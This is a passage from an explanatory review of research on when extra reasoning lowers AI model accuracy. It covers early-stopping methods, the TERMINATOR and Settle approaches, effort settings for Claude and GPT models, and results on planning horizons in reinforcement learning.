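Some models also kept reasoning after the program told them to stop. At early stopping points, nearly half of Qwen3.5-4B's final answers showed signs of this, such as the words "wait" or "hmm", while gpt-oss-20b's showed almost none.

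Nguyen and colleagues also measured how much further reasoning reduced accuracy. They stopped chains of reasoning at random points and collected eight answers at each, then compared the drops in accuracy between earlier and later points with the drops expected by chance if more reasoning never hurt. The observed drops were larger by an average of only 1.2 percentage points, and accuracy generally rose with more reasoning. A stopping method can therefore prevent little harm on average, and it can easily cause more by stopping too soon.

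Nguyen and colleagues found that choosing the best stopping point in hindsight raised accuracy on maths and science questions by 6 to 11 points over full reasoning. But they counted a question as solved if the model answered correctly at any of several reasoning lengths, which rewards lucky guesses.

Agreement and confidence are also poor protection against harmful reasoning because both come from the model itself. A model that has misread a question may repeat a wrong answer with high confidence.

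### Training a model to stop

*Settle* (2026) trains a model to end its own reasoning. The researchers first cut a recorded chain of reasoning at later and later points and have the model give a short answer from each portion. They then train the model to stop where its answer no longer changes and to continue at earlier points. Once trained, the model needs no trial answers, so checking whether to stop adds no computation during use.

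Training a model to stop once its answer is stable can remove wasted reasoning while leaving more time for hard problems. But the training labels depend only on the model's own answers. If a chain of reasoning reaches the right answer halfway through and then switches to a wrong one, the answer becomes stable only after the switch, so the model learns to reason past the right answer. To prevent this, the labels would need to include which answers were correct.

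However, a stopping rule trained on correct labels can still perform poorly. Nguyen and colleagues trained TERMINATOR to recognise the points at which a model could answer maths problems correctly, but it had some of the lowest scores in their comparison.

### Effort settings in 2026 models

Developers also let users influence how long a model reasons. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* describes settings for Claude that range from low, at which Claude skips reasoning on simple tasks, to max, which puts no limit on the depth of reasoning. At the default setting, high, Claude almost always reasons before answering.

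Anthropic suggests starting with xhigh, the second-highest setting, when using Claude Opus 4.7 for programming. It warns that max, the highest setting, usually adds significant cost for a small gain in quality and can lead to overthinking on some tasks, including some that require answers in a fixed format. It doesn't say whether accuracy falls on these tasks, or by how much.

The software company Docker lists six settings for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, from none to max. Its user guide calls xhigh the "most accurate", but that description is not a test result.

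Independent tests show that accuracy can fall at higher settings, as it did for the Gemini model in *CaveBench*, but well-supported cases are rare.

A user can test the settings on tasks with known answers, which provides the outside feedback that the model lacks. But small declines in accuracy are hard to detect. The user would need about 700 separate questions at each setting to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 90% to 85%. Using the same questions at both settings would usually reduce that number.

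### Thinking less or using the results better

Stopping sooner is only one way to prevent harm. In the choice between A and B, the agent avoided the loss by skipping the computation, but the computation was worthwhile only if the agent discounted its result correctly.

Error-minimizing minimax uses a direct score instead of a deeper search only where the direct score is more reliable. AdaMVE predicts several steps ahead but gives less weight to unreliable predictions.

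Li, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Guaranteed Policy Improvement Distilled from Model-Based Planning*, also keep a multi-step plan and use the model's error to limit how much the model's mistakes affect the estimated values. They show that a longer horizon can produce a worse policy even with a perfect model. Their planner estimates the value of the final state by assuming that the agent will then return to its old policy, so a bad old policy can make the estimate misleading. A shorter horizon or a better estimate of the final state's value may help.

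Both remedies require some knowledge of how reliable the agent's thinking is. If the agent can't learn this, a designer with test results can set a fixed limit on thinking. This is cruder than discounting, because the limit also applies to problems where more thinking would help.

Better use of the results can't undo harm that happens during the thinking. In one of Lin's simulated worlds, the wind blew the agent away from its goal while it planned. When it reached an unfamiliar square, it had no record of how useful planning was there, so it planned again and the wind carried it farther. The best approach was to plan for one to three rounds at the start and then move.
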